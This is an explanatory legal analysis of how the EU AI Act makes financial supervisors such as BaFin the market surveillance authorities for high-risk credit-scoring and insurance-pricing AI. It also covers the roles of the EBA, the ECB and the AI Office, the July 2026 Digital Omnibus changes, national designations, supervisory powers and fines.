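# Financial supervisors as market surveillance authorities under the EU AI Act, and the role of the European Banking Authority

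## High-risk AI in finance and the authorities that supervise it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a handful of uses of AI, puts strict duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, requires some disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other AI alone. For many high-risk uses, each member state chooses which public body enforces the rules. But when regulated financial firms such as banks and insurers provide or use high-risk AI in their financial services, Article 74(6) generally makes the national authorities that already supervise those firms responsible for enforcement.

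### Enforcement on the model of product safety

The AI Act's enforcement method comes from product safety law. A company that wants to sell a toy in the EU checks it against the safety rules, keeps documents showing that it did so, and puts the toy on sale. Officials mostly get involved afterwards, inspecting goods already in the shops and ordering companies to correct or withdraw those that fail. Their powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which lawmakers extended to AI. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, any reference in the regulation to a "product" includes AI systems, and any reference to an "economic operator" includes everyone to whom the AI Act applies.

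A market surveillance authority is the public authority that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and can order corrections, withdrawal or fines. It deals mainly with providers and deployers. A provider is a firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a firm that uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both, and has both sets of duties.

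The provider has the heavier duties, which Fimin (2024), a European Commission official working on financial services, lists in *EU AI Act*. The provider must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, document the AI system, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. It must also register the system in an EU database, monitor it after launch and report serious incidents. Before launch, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For credit and insurance systems, the provider does this without an outside body.

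Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and watch for problems. They must tell people when a high-risk system contributed to a decision about them, and explain the decision if asked. A bank or insurer that uses AI for credit scoring, or for life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use.

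A bank can therefore start using a credit-scoring system without any authority having examined it under the AI Act. Financial supervisors normally license a firm and then monitor it for as long as it is in business. They now also have to carry out market surveillance, which covers a product regardless of who made it and usually begins when the product is already in use.

### Which financial uses are high-risk

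Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and point 5 includes two in finance. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals) or establishing their credit score. The other is risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. These categories therefore exclude models that rate companies for business loans and models that price car or home insurance.

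Recital 58 of the AI Act explains why credit scoring is classed as high-risk. A credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and a model trained on past lending can repeat past discrimination. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble that guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

Fraud detection and the calculation of capital requirements are not high-risk uses. Annex III itself exempts fraud detection. Capital requirements are the minimum amount of its own funds that a bank or insurer must hold against losses. Many large banks calculate theirs with internal models, which are their own statistical models approved by their prudential supervisor. Recital 58 excludes these models from the high-risk category when they are used for that purpose.

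The capital exclusion is harder to apply when a bank uses the same estimate for more than one purpose. A bank can use its estimate of how likely a borrower is to default both to calculate its capital and to decide on that borrower's loan application. On the plain wording of Annex III, the loan decision is a high-risk use but the capital calculation is not, so a bank would have to consider how it uses a model's output as well as why it first built the model.

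A general exemption from the high-risk category also exists for systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or do preparatory work. It will rarely cover credit scoring, because scoring a loan applicant is profiling in almost any sense of the word and, as Fimin noted, a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Some banks may have a better chance arguing that their simplest statistical scorecards are not AI systems, a point still in dispute.

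*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (September 2025), a factsheet from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's agency for banking regulation, gives the EBA's latest figure for the share of EU banks using AI as 92%, with the remaining 8% testing or discussing it. This counts banks with any AI, whether they use it to approve loans or to write up minutes of meetings. The factsheet groups the banks' uses under six headings: grouping clients by behaviour, improving internal processes, credit scoring, detecting fraud and money laundering, risk modelling, and customer support. Only credit scoring clearly matches Annex III, so the 92% is a poor guide to how many systems the high-risk rules will cover, which is probably a small part of the total.

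Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Unlike the older figures, this one covers a single technology at the larger banks, and again most of that use has nothing to do with deciding who gets credit.

### The supervisors

Financial supervision has two branches. Prudential supervisors check whether a financial firm is sound and has enough capital, so that a bank can absorb its bad loans and an insurer can pay its claims. Conduct supervisors check how a firm treats its customers, for instance whether it explains the terms of a mortgage or sells people policies they have no use for. Germany gives both jobs to one national body, BaFin, while the Netherlands divides them between its central bank and a separate Authority for the Financial Markets. A credit-scoring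 system that treats applicants unfairly is primarily a conduct problem, but it becomes a prudential one too if it is badly wrong about who will repay.

The European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities together supervise banks in the euro area and any other participating states through the Single Supervisory Mechanism. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks, known as significant banks, and national authorities supervise the rest. The ECB's role is prudential, and how a bank treats its borrowers remains a national matter.

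The EBA drafts common rules for banks and works on supervisory convergence, which means getting national supervisors to apply those rules in the same way. It does not supervise ordinary banks day to day. Its founding regulation also makes it responsible for monitoring financial innovation, which includes AI. The EBA (2025) described this work as a mix of regular surveys of banks, published analysis, consumer warnings and common expectations for supervisors, which it carries out with national authorities and others.

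The EBA's sister agencies are the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which covers insurance and pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which covers securities markets. EIOPA matters more here because one of the two high-risk uses is in insurance, while Annex III has no separate entry for securities markets. The three agencies are known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs). In their joint autumn 2026 risk update, announced in the EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026), they counted emerging technologies among the key vulnerabilities of the EU financial system.

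### Why lawmakers chose financial supervisors

Lawmakers set out their reasoning in the preamble, in *Recital 158* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). EU financial law already contains rules on internal governance and risk management, which firms must also follow when they use AI. A bank's supervisor can therefore already ask how the bank controls its lending models. If a separate authority enforced the AI Act on those models, two bodies would examine the same process under different laws and might reach different conclusions. Lawmakers wanted "coherent application and enforcement" of both laws, and they expected supervisors to build the AI checks into their existing procedures.

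A bank meets certain AI Act duties by meeting the matching duties in banking law, a rule known as deemed compliance. The same rule applies to insurers, insurance intermediaries and other financial firms with similar governance requirements, so that no part of the sector has an advantage.

The recital also names six financial laws whose supervisors lawmakers had in mind. Three are mainly prudential: the regulation and the directive on bank capital and supervision, and the Solvency II directive for insurers. The other three, on consumer credit, mortgages and the sale of insurance, mainly protect customers, so lawmakers were evidently thinking of conduct supervisors as well as prudential ones. Including conduct supervisors strengthens the argument that financial supervisors already have the relevant expertise. For prudential supervisors, that argument is convincing on documentation, risk management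 and monitoring, which bank examiners look at all the time. It is weaker on discrimination, because they have had less reason to check whether a model is unfair to a particular group of applicants as long as the loans get repaid.

The Commission's original proposal of 21 April 2021 contained a broader version of the rule, in Article 63(4). It covered every AI system that a regulated financial institution placed on the market or used, high-risk or not, and assigned them all to the institution's financial supervisor. A recital in that draft included the ECB among the possible authorities. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023.

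The final text, now Article 74(6) and (7), is narrower. It applies only to national authorities and to high-risk AI systems directly connected to a firm's financial services. Member states also gained the right to choose another authority. In November 2024 Fimin, still using the old article number, wrote that they could do so in "justified circumstances". The wording in the published law is "appropriate circumstances", which seems to give governments slightly more room.

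### The dates, and systems already in use

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, changing its timetable. The current dates for credit and insurance systems are as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for member states to designate their authorities |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
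| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, which covers Article 74 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems |

The last of these dates was also originally 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed it because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were member states in setting up their authorities. For sixteen months, Article 74 therefore applies but the main duties it is meant to enforce do not. The provisions that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed. Supervisors can use the time to hire and prepare, but they have little to enforce on credit scoring until it ends.

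Many existing systems will be exempt when the high-risk duties begin. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppose a bank puts a new credit model into service in March 2027. On 2 December 2027, the bank will have no duties under the high-risk rules for that model, as provider or deployer. It will not need a conformity assessment, and the AI Act will not require it to explain the model's decisions to applicants, although data protection and consumer credit law may. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Ordinary commercial banks have no such deadline, and only the Act's outright bans apply to the old model throughout.

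The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so according to recital 39 of the amending law, one unit lawfully on the market before the start date is enough to exempt later copies. A software company that sells a scoring system to one bank in 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks in 2029 without new obligations. Postponing the start date by sixteen months also enlarged the exempt group, which now includes the models that banks launch during that time. This gives a bank with a nearly finished model a reason to launch it before December 2027.

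Much then depends on what counts as a significant change, because banks regularly re-estimate their credit models on fresh data as borrowers and the economy change. Re-estimating only a scorecard's weights looks like keeping the same design, whereas replacing the scorecard with a machine-learning model, or adding a new source such as bank transaction data, looks like changing it. The Act gives limited guidance on cases in between. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment. A model from before December 2027 will normally have had no such assessment, so its supervisor will have to apply the rest of the definition and judge whether the change alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements,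 which the old model never had to meet.

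## Which authority is responsible for which AI system

Article 74(6) is the starting point for working out which authority checks the compliance of a high-risk credit or insurance system. It applies to high-risk AI systems that a financial institution regulated by EU financial services law places on the market, puts into service or uses. In the current text, as shown on the European Commission's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* page, the market surveillance authority for such a system is the national authority that supervises the institution, but only in so far as the supply or use of the system is "in direct connection with the provision of those financial services". A system that fails any of these conditions normally falls under another authority.

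### The conditions in Article 74(6)

Article 74(6) applies only to high-risk AI systems. A bank's customer chatbot usually isn't high-risk, although the bank must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. When a member state designates its authorities, it decides which one checks chatbots that aren't high-risk.

Germany's implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), goes further than the article. It makes BaFin responsible for every AI system directly connected with a regulated financial activity, whether or not the system is high-risk. The regulator could therefore begin monitoring before the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027. Starling Insights' *BaFin Begins Monitoring Firms' Use of AI* (2026) reported that BaFin began in July 2026 with the rules on transparency, banned practices and staff training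 in AI.

Another condition is that a regulated financial institution supplies or uses the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant definitions, which are broad. A firm places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies it to a deployer for first use, or starts using it itself. A bank that builds a model only for its own use therefore meets the condition. A phone company's system for scoring customers before giving them a contract is high-risk, but the company is not a regulated financial institution, so it answers to the general AI authority.

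It is less clear which firms count as financial institutions. Recital 158 names six financial laws, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, could not tell whether that list is complete. It probably isn't, since the recital introduces the laws with "in particular", and other EU laws regulate payment firms and investment firms. Germany avoided the problem by listing 25 types of firm, including payment institutions, crowdfunding platforms and pension funds. The government also added firms that BaFin supervises under purely German law, as it explained in the memorandum to its bill (Deutscher Bundestag).

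Only a national authority can act as a market surveillance authority. The German government concluded that the AI Act gives no market surveillance tasks to the ECB or the EBA, so BaFin also covers the large banks that the ECB supervises directly.

The "direct connection" condition is the hardest to apply. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou set out a broad and a narrow reading. The broad reading follows recital 158 and covers any AI system that a supervised institution provides or uses. Under the narrow reading, the system must also serve the financial activity, so software that controls the temperature of a bank's computer rooms would not qualify. The narrow reading seems right, because the broad one would make the words "in direct connection" redundant, and a recital cannot override an article.

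Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance qualify on either reading. The choice matters for recruitment, because AI that filters job applications is high-risk under a different point of Annex III. Germany took the narrow view. Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's work on cyber risks and technology, said that BaFin will act when firms use AI for activities that need its authorisation, and that other authorities are responsible for recruitment systems.

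Germany's banking associations had asked parliament to delete the "direct connection" wording and make BaFin responsible for all the AI in a bank (Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, 2026). They argued that a bank manages its risks under one company-wide framework, which BaFin already knows well. Parliament kept the wording. The banks are probably right that two authorities will cost them more, but a bank's CV filter raises much the same questions as a car maker's, and BaFin has no special knowledge of hiring.

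Obermöller's test does not settle some cases. For example, a bank might use software that infers a caller's emotions from their voice while they ask for a loan. Emotion recognition is high-risk under Annex III and lending needs a licence, but the software does not decide who gets the loan. The German government accepted that systems other than credit scoring and insurance pricing could have a direct connection to financial services, but gave no examples.

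### The option to name another authority

Article 74(7) lets a member state give the job to "another relevant authority" in appropriate circumstances, provided it ensures coordination. A small country might prefer this if it has only a few AI specialists and wants them in one place.

The Act does not specify which circumstances are appropriate. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found the same gap in Article 74(3), which offers a similar option for products such as medical devices and toys. They also read Article 74(7) as ruling out the authority that handles ordinary product surveillance. The article contains no such limit, and recital 158 refers only to "another authority", so a government could probably choose its general AI authority.

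The financial supervisor keeps its powers under banking law even if a government names another body as the market surveillance authority, so two authorities would then examine the same credit model. Lawmakers had wanted to avoid this duplication, which may be why they allow that choice only if the authorities coordinate.

### Where the AI Office takes over

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some AI systems in place of national authorities. It enforces the Act on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Under Article 75(1), as the European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026, the AI Office also has exclusive competence over a system built on such a model when the same provider developed both. The amendment extended this to cases where the two developers belong to the same undertaking, a term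 that in EU law generally means a single economic unit and can include a whole corporate group.

The AI Office's exclusive competence does not cover systems "provided by" financial institutions, insofar as those systems fall under Article 74(6). This exception is narrower than Article 74(6), which also includes systems that financial institutions only use. So if a bank buys a product that an AI lab built on the lab's own model, the lab answers to the AI Office. The bank still answers to its national supervisor, because the AI Office's exclusive competence extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider.

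The exception is also limited to high-risk systems. If a banking group trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to build a customer chatbot that is not high-risk, Article 74(6) does not cover the chatbot, so the AI Office supervises it. German law appears to make BaFin responsible for the same chatbot, but national law cannot override an EU regulation.

The AI Office also has sole authority over AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. This rule has no exception for finance. If a bank offered instalment loans at the checkout of a designated online marketplace, with its scoring system built into the site, the AI Office would supervise the bank as both provider and deployer of that system. The national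 supervisor would presumably still oversee the bank's use of the same model in its branches.

Lawmakers said they wanted the Commission to enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act coherently on these platforms. They did not discuss the effect on lenders, and the result may be an oversight. A bank could try to avoid this result by arguing that its system is not "integrated into" the platform, for instance if the marketplace only forwards the application and displays the bank's answer.

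A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office is responsible for can refer the case to the Office under Article 75(2a). It must have well-founded reasons, and its request must name the provider or deployer and set out the facts and the provisions at issue. The request goes through the country's single point of contact, the authority that handles communication with the EU on the AI Act. Within four months, the AI Office must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome, but it has no deadline for finishing the case.

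News of serious incidents can also reach the affected bank's supervisor indirectly. For high-risk systems under the AI Office, the provider reports incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an AI lab has its representative in Ireland and its system harms customers of a German bank, the AI Office passes the report to an Irish authority. BaFin would have to hear about it from the bank or from Irish authorities. However, the AI Office must notify the authority responsible for the German market before restricting or withdrawing the system there.

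### One bank with five systems

Suppose a German bank uses five high-risk AI systems, all launched after the high-risk duties begin. The bank's financial supervisor is BaFin. Germany's general AI authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. The bank is the deployer of all five systems, but the provider varies.

| System | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the bank as deployer |
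|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model that the bank built itself | BaFin | BaFin |
| Credit-scoring system bought from a software company | Unclear: BaFin or the Bundesnetzagentur | BaFin |
| CV-screening software bought from a software company | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Credit assistant that an AI lab built on its own model and sells to banks | AI Office | BaFin |
| Credit system that the bank's group built on its own general-purpose model | BaFin if the bank is the provider; probably the AI Office if another group company is | The same authority as for the provider |

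The system that the bank built itself is the easiest case. BaFin is responsible for it, and would be even if the bank had built it on an AI lab's general-purpose model, since the bank would be the provider of the system and the lab the provider of the model. The AI Office would supervise only the lab's model.

The scoring system from a software company is harder to assign, and may be the most common unclear case. One argument for BaFin is that a bank uses the system, and Article 74(6) makes the bank's supervisor the authority for such systems without distinguishing the provider's duties from the deployer's. German law has similar wording. It would also make sense for BaFin to examine the bank's use of the system and the vendor's technical documents together.

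The argument against making BaFin responsible for the software company is that the article limits the supervisor's role to AI systems supplied or used in direct connection with the institution's financial services. The software company provides no financial services, so its sale to the bank could fall outside that limit. There is also a practical problem, because if a German phone company bought the same scoring system, BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur could both claim responsibility for the software company and disagree about the same documents. The wording slightly favours BaFin, but the two authorities will probably have to agree on how to handle such cases.

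The table's answer for the credit assistant assumes that the lab sells it for credit decisions. If the lab sold a general assistant and the bank used it to score applicants, Article 25 of the Act would make the bank the provider of a high-risk system. BaFin would then probably supervise the bank as both provider and deployer.

Which authority supervises the group's own system depends on which company is the provider. If the bank puts the system into service under its own name, the provider is a financial institution, so the exception applies and BaFin supervises the system. But large groups often have a separate technology company, which may not be a regulated financial institution. If that company is the provider, the exception does not apply on its plain wording. The AI Office would then supervise both the technology company and the bank, because they belong to the same undertaking, and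 BaFin would have no market surveillance role over a system used to decide who gets the bank's loans.

Lawmakers probably did not want this. They explained in recital 31 of the amending law that responsibility should stay with national authorities in certain cases, in particular where a sector has its own supervision. A court might therefore read the exception broadly. Until one does, a group may be able to influence who supervises its credit system by choosing which company puts its name on it.

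### What member states have done

The seven countries discussed here have mostly left AI systems in finance to their financial supervisors. They differ more in the general authority they have appointed alongside those supervisors. Spain, for example, created a new AI agency, while France relies on existing bodies (SAFE Finance Blog).

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 confirms the central bank, the securities regulator Consob and the insurance supervisor IVASS as market surveillance authorities under Article 74(6), and makes the national cybersecurity agency the single point of contact. In 2025, Ireland designated its central bank, which handles both prudential and conduct supervision, as a market surveillance authority by ministerial regulation.

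Luxembourg's bill would divide responsibility for AI systems by sector. The financial supervisor, the CSSF, would oversee AI systems directly connected to financial services, and the Commissariat aux Assurances would oversee those in insurance, according to the National Law Review's *EU and Luxembourg Update on the European Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bill was still before parliament in January 2026.

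Spain's draft law of March 2025 followed a similar pattern, assigning credit scoring to the central bank and insurance to the insurance directorate. The French government's plan of September 2025 made the ACPR, which supervises both banks and insurers, responsible for the financial sector, and made the consumer protection and competition directorate the single point of contact. Both were proposals, and details may have changed since.

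Dividing the work by sector is fairly easy, because a firm is usually either a bank or an insurer. Dividing it is harder in the Netherlands, where the central bank is the prudential supervisor and the Authority for the Financial Markets is the conduct supervisor, often for the same firm. Article 74(6) refers only to the authority responsible for "financial supervision", which describes them both. Recital 158 adds that authorities should act "within their respective competences", but a credit model that misjudges one group of applicants is a matter for both. In November 2024, the Dutch regulators coordinating the preparations recommended that the two authorities share responsibility for finance. The two will need to agree on who leads, or a bank could face two investigations of the same model.

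Germany has the most detailed arrangement of the seven. Its law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) described the model as a hybrid, in which existing supervisors keep the sectors they know and the Bundesnetzagentur takes most of the rest. The Bundesnetzagentur is also the single point of contact, so BaFin would send a referral to the AI Office through it. BaFin may contact EU bodies directly for its regular reporting duties if there are legal obstacles to going through the Bundesnetzagentur.

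People can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about any AI system. If the complaint concerns a bank's credit model, the Bundesnetzagentur forwards it to BaFin and tells the complainant that BaFin is now responsible. The Bundesnetzagentur also runs a coordination centre, which helps other authorities with difficult cases on request and tries to get them to answer common legal questions consistently. The law gives the centre no power to overrule BaFin.

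The government does not seem to expect much joint work. Its memorandum estimates that BaFin will cooperate with other authorities on ten cases a year, spending about 49 hours on each. That looks low if the two authorities have to decide which of them is responsible for each vendor that sells scoring systems to both banks and phone companies. While the law was still a draft, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warned that data protection, market surveillance and sector authorities could examine the same AI system at the same time, and that the centre could not entirely prevent this.

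All seven countries have left banks and insurers with their financial supervisors. The German government stated in its memorandum that it was not using the Article 74(7) derogation, which is accurate for banks and insurers but doubtful for brokers. The final law assigns financial firms outside BaFin's remit to their own financial supervisor, but it excludes several kinds of intermediary from this rule, including insurance and mortgage brokers. These intermediaries appear to come under the Bundesnetzagentur by default.

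Yet EU financial law regulates these brokers, and recital 158 names both directives concerned. If a mortgage broker uses AI to assess borrowers before passing them to a bank, Article 74(6) seems to make the authority that supervises the broker under the mortgage rules responsible for the system. Giving that responsibility to the Bundesnetzagentur therefore looks like using the derogation without saying so. This may still be lawful, since the coordination centre could satisfy the condition that the member state ensures coordination.

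## What the supervisors can do and how this fits with bank supervision

A financial supervisor that becomes a market surveillance authority keeps its powers under banking law and gains new ones under the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation. Suppose a German bank builds a credit-scoring model and launches it in March 2028, after the high-risk duties begin. A consumer group then notices that the bank refuses applicants born outside the EU far more often than other applicants with similar incomes. BaFin is responsible for the case, and the bank has the duties of both provider and deployer.

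### From a complaint to the bank's files

A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 and ask the bank for an explanation under Article 86, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises. The explanation covers only her case, so it will not show how the model treats other people born abroad. BaFin must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to investigate. The Act also does not give her compensation, so she would have to seek that under other laws.

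BaFin would probably start with the bank's files. Under Article 74(12), the bank must give it full access to the model's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as BaFin needs them for its work. BaFin can do this remotely, for instance through a software interface. It can also test the model with invented applicants who differ only in their place of birth, or in something that tends to go with it, such as a short credit history.

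The data will not always include the characteristics needed to check a model for bias. Banks record place of birth when they check a customer's identity, but they rarely record ethnic origin or religion, which data protection law treats as sensitive. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers. Banks do not have to use it, however, and a bank that has never collected data on religion may not know whether its model disadvantages a religious minority.

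BaFin can see the model's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets both conditions in Article 74(13). The code must be necessary to assess whether the model meets the high-risk requirements, and BaFin must have exhausted tests and audits based on the bank's data and documents, or found them insufficient. BaFin will seldom need the code in a discrimination case, because the documents for a simple scorecard list the weight of every variable, and bias in a more complex model usually comes from the data. The code would matter more if BaFin suspected that the bank was running a different model from the one it had documented.

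### Correcting or stopping the model

BaFin must begin a formal evaluation once it has sufficient reason to think the model endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the procedure. BaFin has to check the model against all the Act's requirements, including those not raised in a complaint. If it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights and cooperate fully with them.

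The Act contains no general ban on discrimination in lending, because other laws deal with that. BaFin therefore checks whether the bank took the required steps to detect, prevent and correct bias. If the bank took them all and the model still discriminates, BaFin can use Article 82, which covers systems that comply with the Act but endanger fundamental rights.

BaFin must normally give the bank at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order. It can then require the bank to correct the model or stop using it within no more than 15 working days. That is very little time to rebuild and validate a credit model, so the bank would more likely go back temporarily to an older scorecard or have its staff decide on the loans.

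If the bank does not do enough by the deadline, BaFin must itself restrict or prohibit the model and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, BaFin's measure counts as justified. If one does, the Commission decides whether it is. This stage makes most sense for products sold in several countries. Other governments will have little reason to object to an order about a model that one bank uses in Germany.

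The procedure is poorly suited to in-house models, as the European Central Bank (2021) pointed out in its opinion on the draft Act. Withdrawing a product keeps it from reaching the market, and the draft defined a recall as getting a system back from its users. Neither would necessarily stop a bank from using a model it had never supplied to anyone else. Lawmakers later widened the definition of a recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling it. The definition still refers to a system "made available to deployers", which is awkward wording for a model that a bank supplies to itself. The problem is probably small in practice, because BaFin can also order the bank to bring the model into compliance, and few banks would openly defy their supervisor.

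### Fines

For most breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The maximum fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the July 2026 law extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

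These are maximum amounts. When setting a fine, BaFin must consider the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected and any fines other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. A data protection authority, for example, could fine the bank over the same model.

The 3% ceiling applies to the duties listed in Article 99(4). The list omits the bank's duties to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and to explain decisions to applicants, so penalties for breaching those duties depend on national law. However, the new Article 75c lets the AI Office apply the 3% ceiling to any breach of the Act by a firm it supervises. A lender that skipped the fundamental rights assessment could therefore face a much larger fine from the AI Office than from its national supervisor, and there is no obvious reason for the difference.

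### Equality and data protection bodies

Equality bodies and data protection authorities may also want to investigate the bank. The original text, still shown on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, let them request AI Act documentation for high-risk systems and required them to inform the market surveillance authority. It did not specify whom they should ask, but the natural reading was that they could ask the bank directly.

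Since July 2026, authorities that protect fundamental rights have had to send Article 77 requests to the market surveillance authority. In this case, an equality body would ask BaFin for the file, and could do so only if it needed the file for its own mandate. BaFin must provide the file without undue delay, getting the documents from the bank where necessary. If the documents do not settle whether the bank broke the law, the equality body can ask BaFin to organise a technical test of the model, and BaFin must involve it closely. The power to request a test may be more useful than access to the file, because few equality bodies have the staff to test a credit model themselves.

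Under the new route, the bank doesn't have to answer several authorities separately, but the equality body depends on BaFin. The requirement to act "without undue delay" sets no deadline in days. Before lawmakers settled the text, the *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* from IHREC, Ireland's human rights and equality commission, called for changes that would help equality bodies obtain and understand the files promptly. IHREC also wanted market surveillance authorities to draw on fundamental rights expertise.

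The EU's data protection bodies supported closer cooperation but asked lawmakers to clarify the supervisors' administrative role and to preserve data protection authorities' independence and powers, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. Lawmakers largely met the second request by specifying in recital 36 of the amending law that these bodies keep any existing power to demand information directly from firms. A data protection authority can therefore still demand information from a bank under data protection law, while an equality body without similar powers has to get it through BaFin.

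### Duties that a bank meets through financial services law

Because of deemed compliance, BaFin does not check every AI Act duty separately when it evaluates the model. However, deemed compliance covers only some of the duties. The bank can merge some of the remaining ones with its existing processes, but it has to handle the others separately.

| AI Act duty | How a bank meets it |
|---|---|
| Quality management, as provider | Mostly through the governance rules in financial services law |
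| Monitoring the system in use, as deployer | Through the same governance rules |
| Keeping technical documents and logs | As part of the records it already keeps under financial services law |
| Risk management for the AI system | Separate duty, but the bank can merge it with existing risk processes |
| Monitoring after launch, as provider | Separate duty, but the bank can merge it with existing systems if protection is equivalent |
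| Reporting serious incidents | Separate duty, narrower if equivalent reporting rules already apply |
| Data quality, human oversight, accuracy, conformity assessment and registration | Separately, under the AI Act |
| Fundamental rights assessment, and informing applicants | Separately, under the AI Act |

The quality management rule is the most important case of deemed compliance. A provider must have written procedures for designing and testing its systems, managing data, keeping records and assigning responsibility. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, a bank meets these requirements by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Deemed compliance does not cover the risk management system, monitoring after launch or the reporting of serious incidents.

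Deemed compliance can cover a procedure without covering its result. A bank's governance rules can count as compliance with the AI Act's rules on data management procedures, for example, but the data the bank used to train its model must still meet the Act's quality requirements. BaFin could therefore accept the bank's procedures and still find that the training data were biased.

Merging gives a bank less relief, because it still has to meet the whole duty. Under the rule on monitoring after launch, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a firm may build the AI Act's elements into its existing monitoring only if the result protects people equally well. A bank that already tracks how often its borrowers default could add a regular comparison of refusal rates between groups. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months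 before the duties begin.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a credit model can qualify. Banks already report major technology failures under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. If DORA's reporting rules count as equivalent to the AI Act's, the AI Act only requires a bank to report fundamental rights breaches, such as discrimination, to BaFin. Banks would then not have to report system failures twice.

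Deemed compliance depends on banks' existing governance working for AI, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The ECB held workshops with 13 banks in 2025 on credit scoring and fraud detection. According to the law firm Linklaters, about half had introduced dedicated AI policies or committees, but the ECB found only a few examples of banks adapting their data management standards to AI effectively. The sample is small, but weak data management is a common reason credit models go wrong. Supervisors would be unwise to accept a bank's general governance framework as proof that the bank controls its AI.

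### What the European Central Bank does

To apply deemed compliance, BaFin must first know whether the bank complied with the governance rules. The ECB checks this for the largest banks, although it has no role in enforcing the AI Act.

The ECB had asked to be kept out of market surveillance in 2021, in response to the Commission's draft. It argued that market surveillance protects individuals from harmful AI systems, whereas its job is to keep banks sound. The EU treaties allow lawmakers to give the ECB tasks in prudential supervision only. The draft would also have made the conformity assessment of banks' credit-scoring systems part of the regular supervisory review of each bank. The ECB objected that several elements of the assessment might not be prudential. Lawmakers dropped the link with the supervisory review from the final Act.

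In its opinion of 13 March 2026 on the draft Digital Omnibus (CON/2026/10), the European Central Bank (2026) confirmed that it neither enforces the AI Act nor needs to apply it when supervising banks. Its complaint was about information sharing under the second subparagraph of Article 74(7), which says that national market surveillance authorities that supervise banks in the Single Supervisory Mechanism should report to the ECB, without delay, any findings that may interest it as prudential supervisor. For example, if BaFin discovers that a large bank trained its credit model on flawed data, the ECB will want to know, because the bank may also be misjudging how many borrowers will default.

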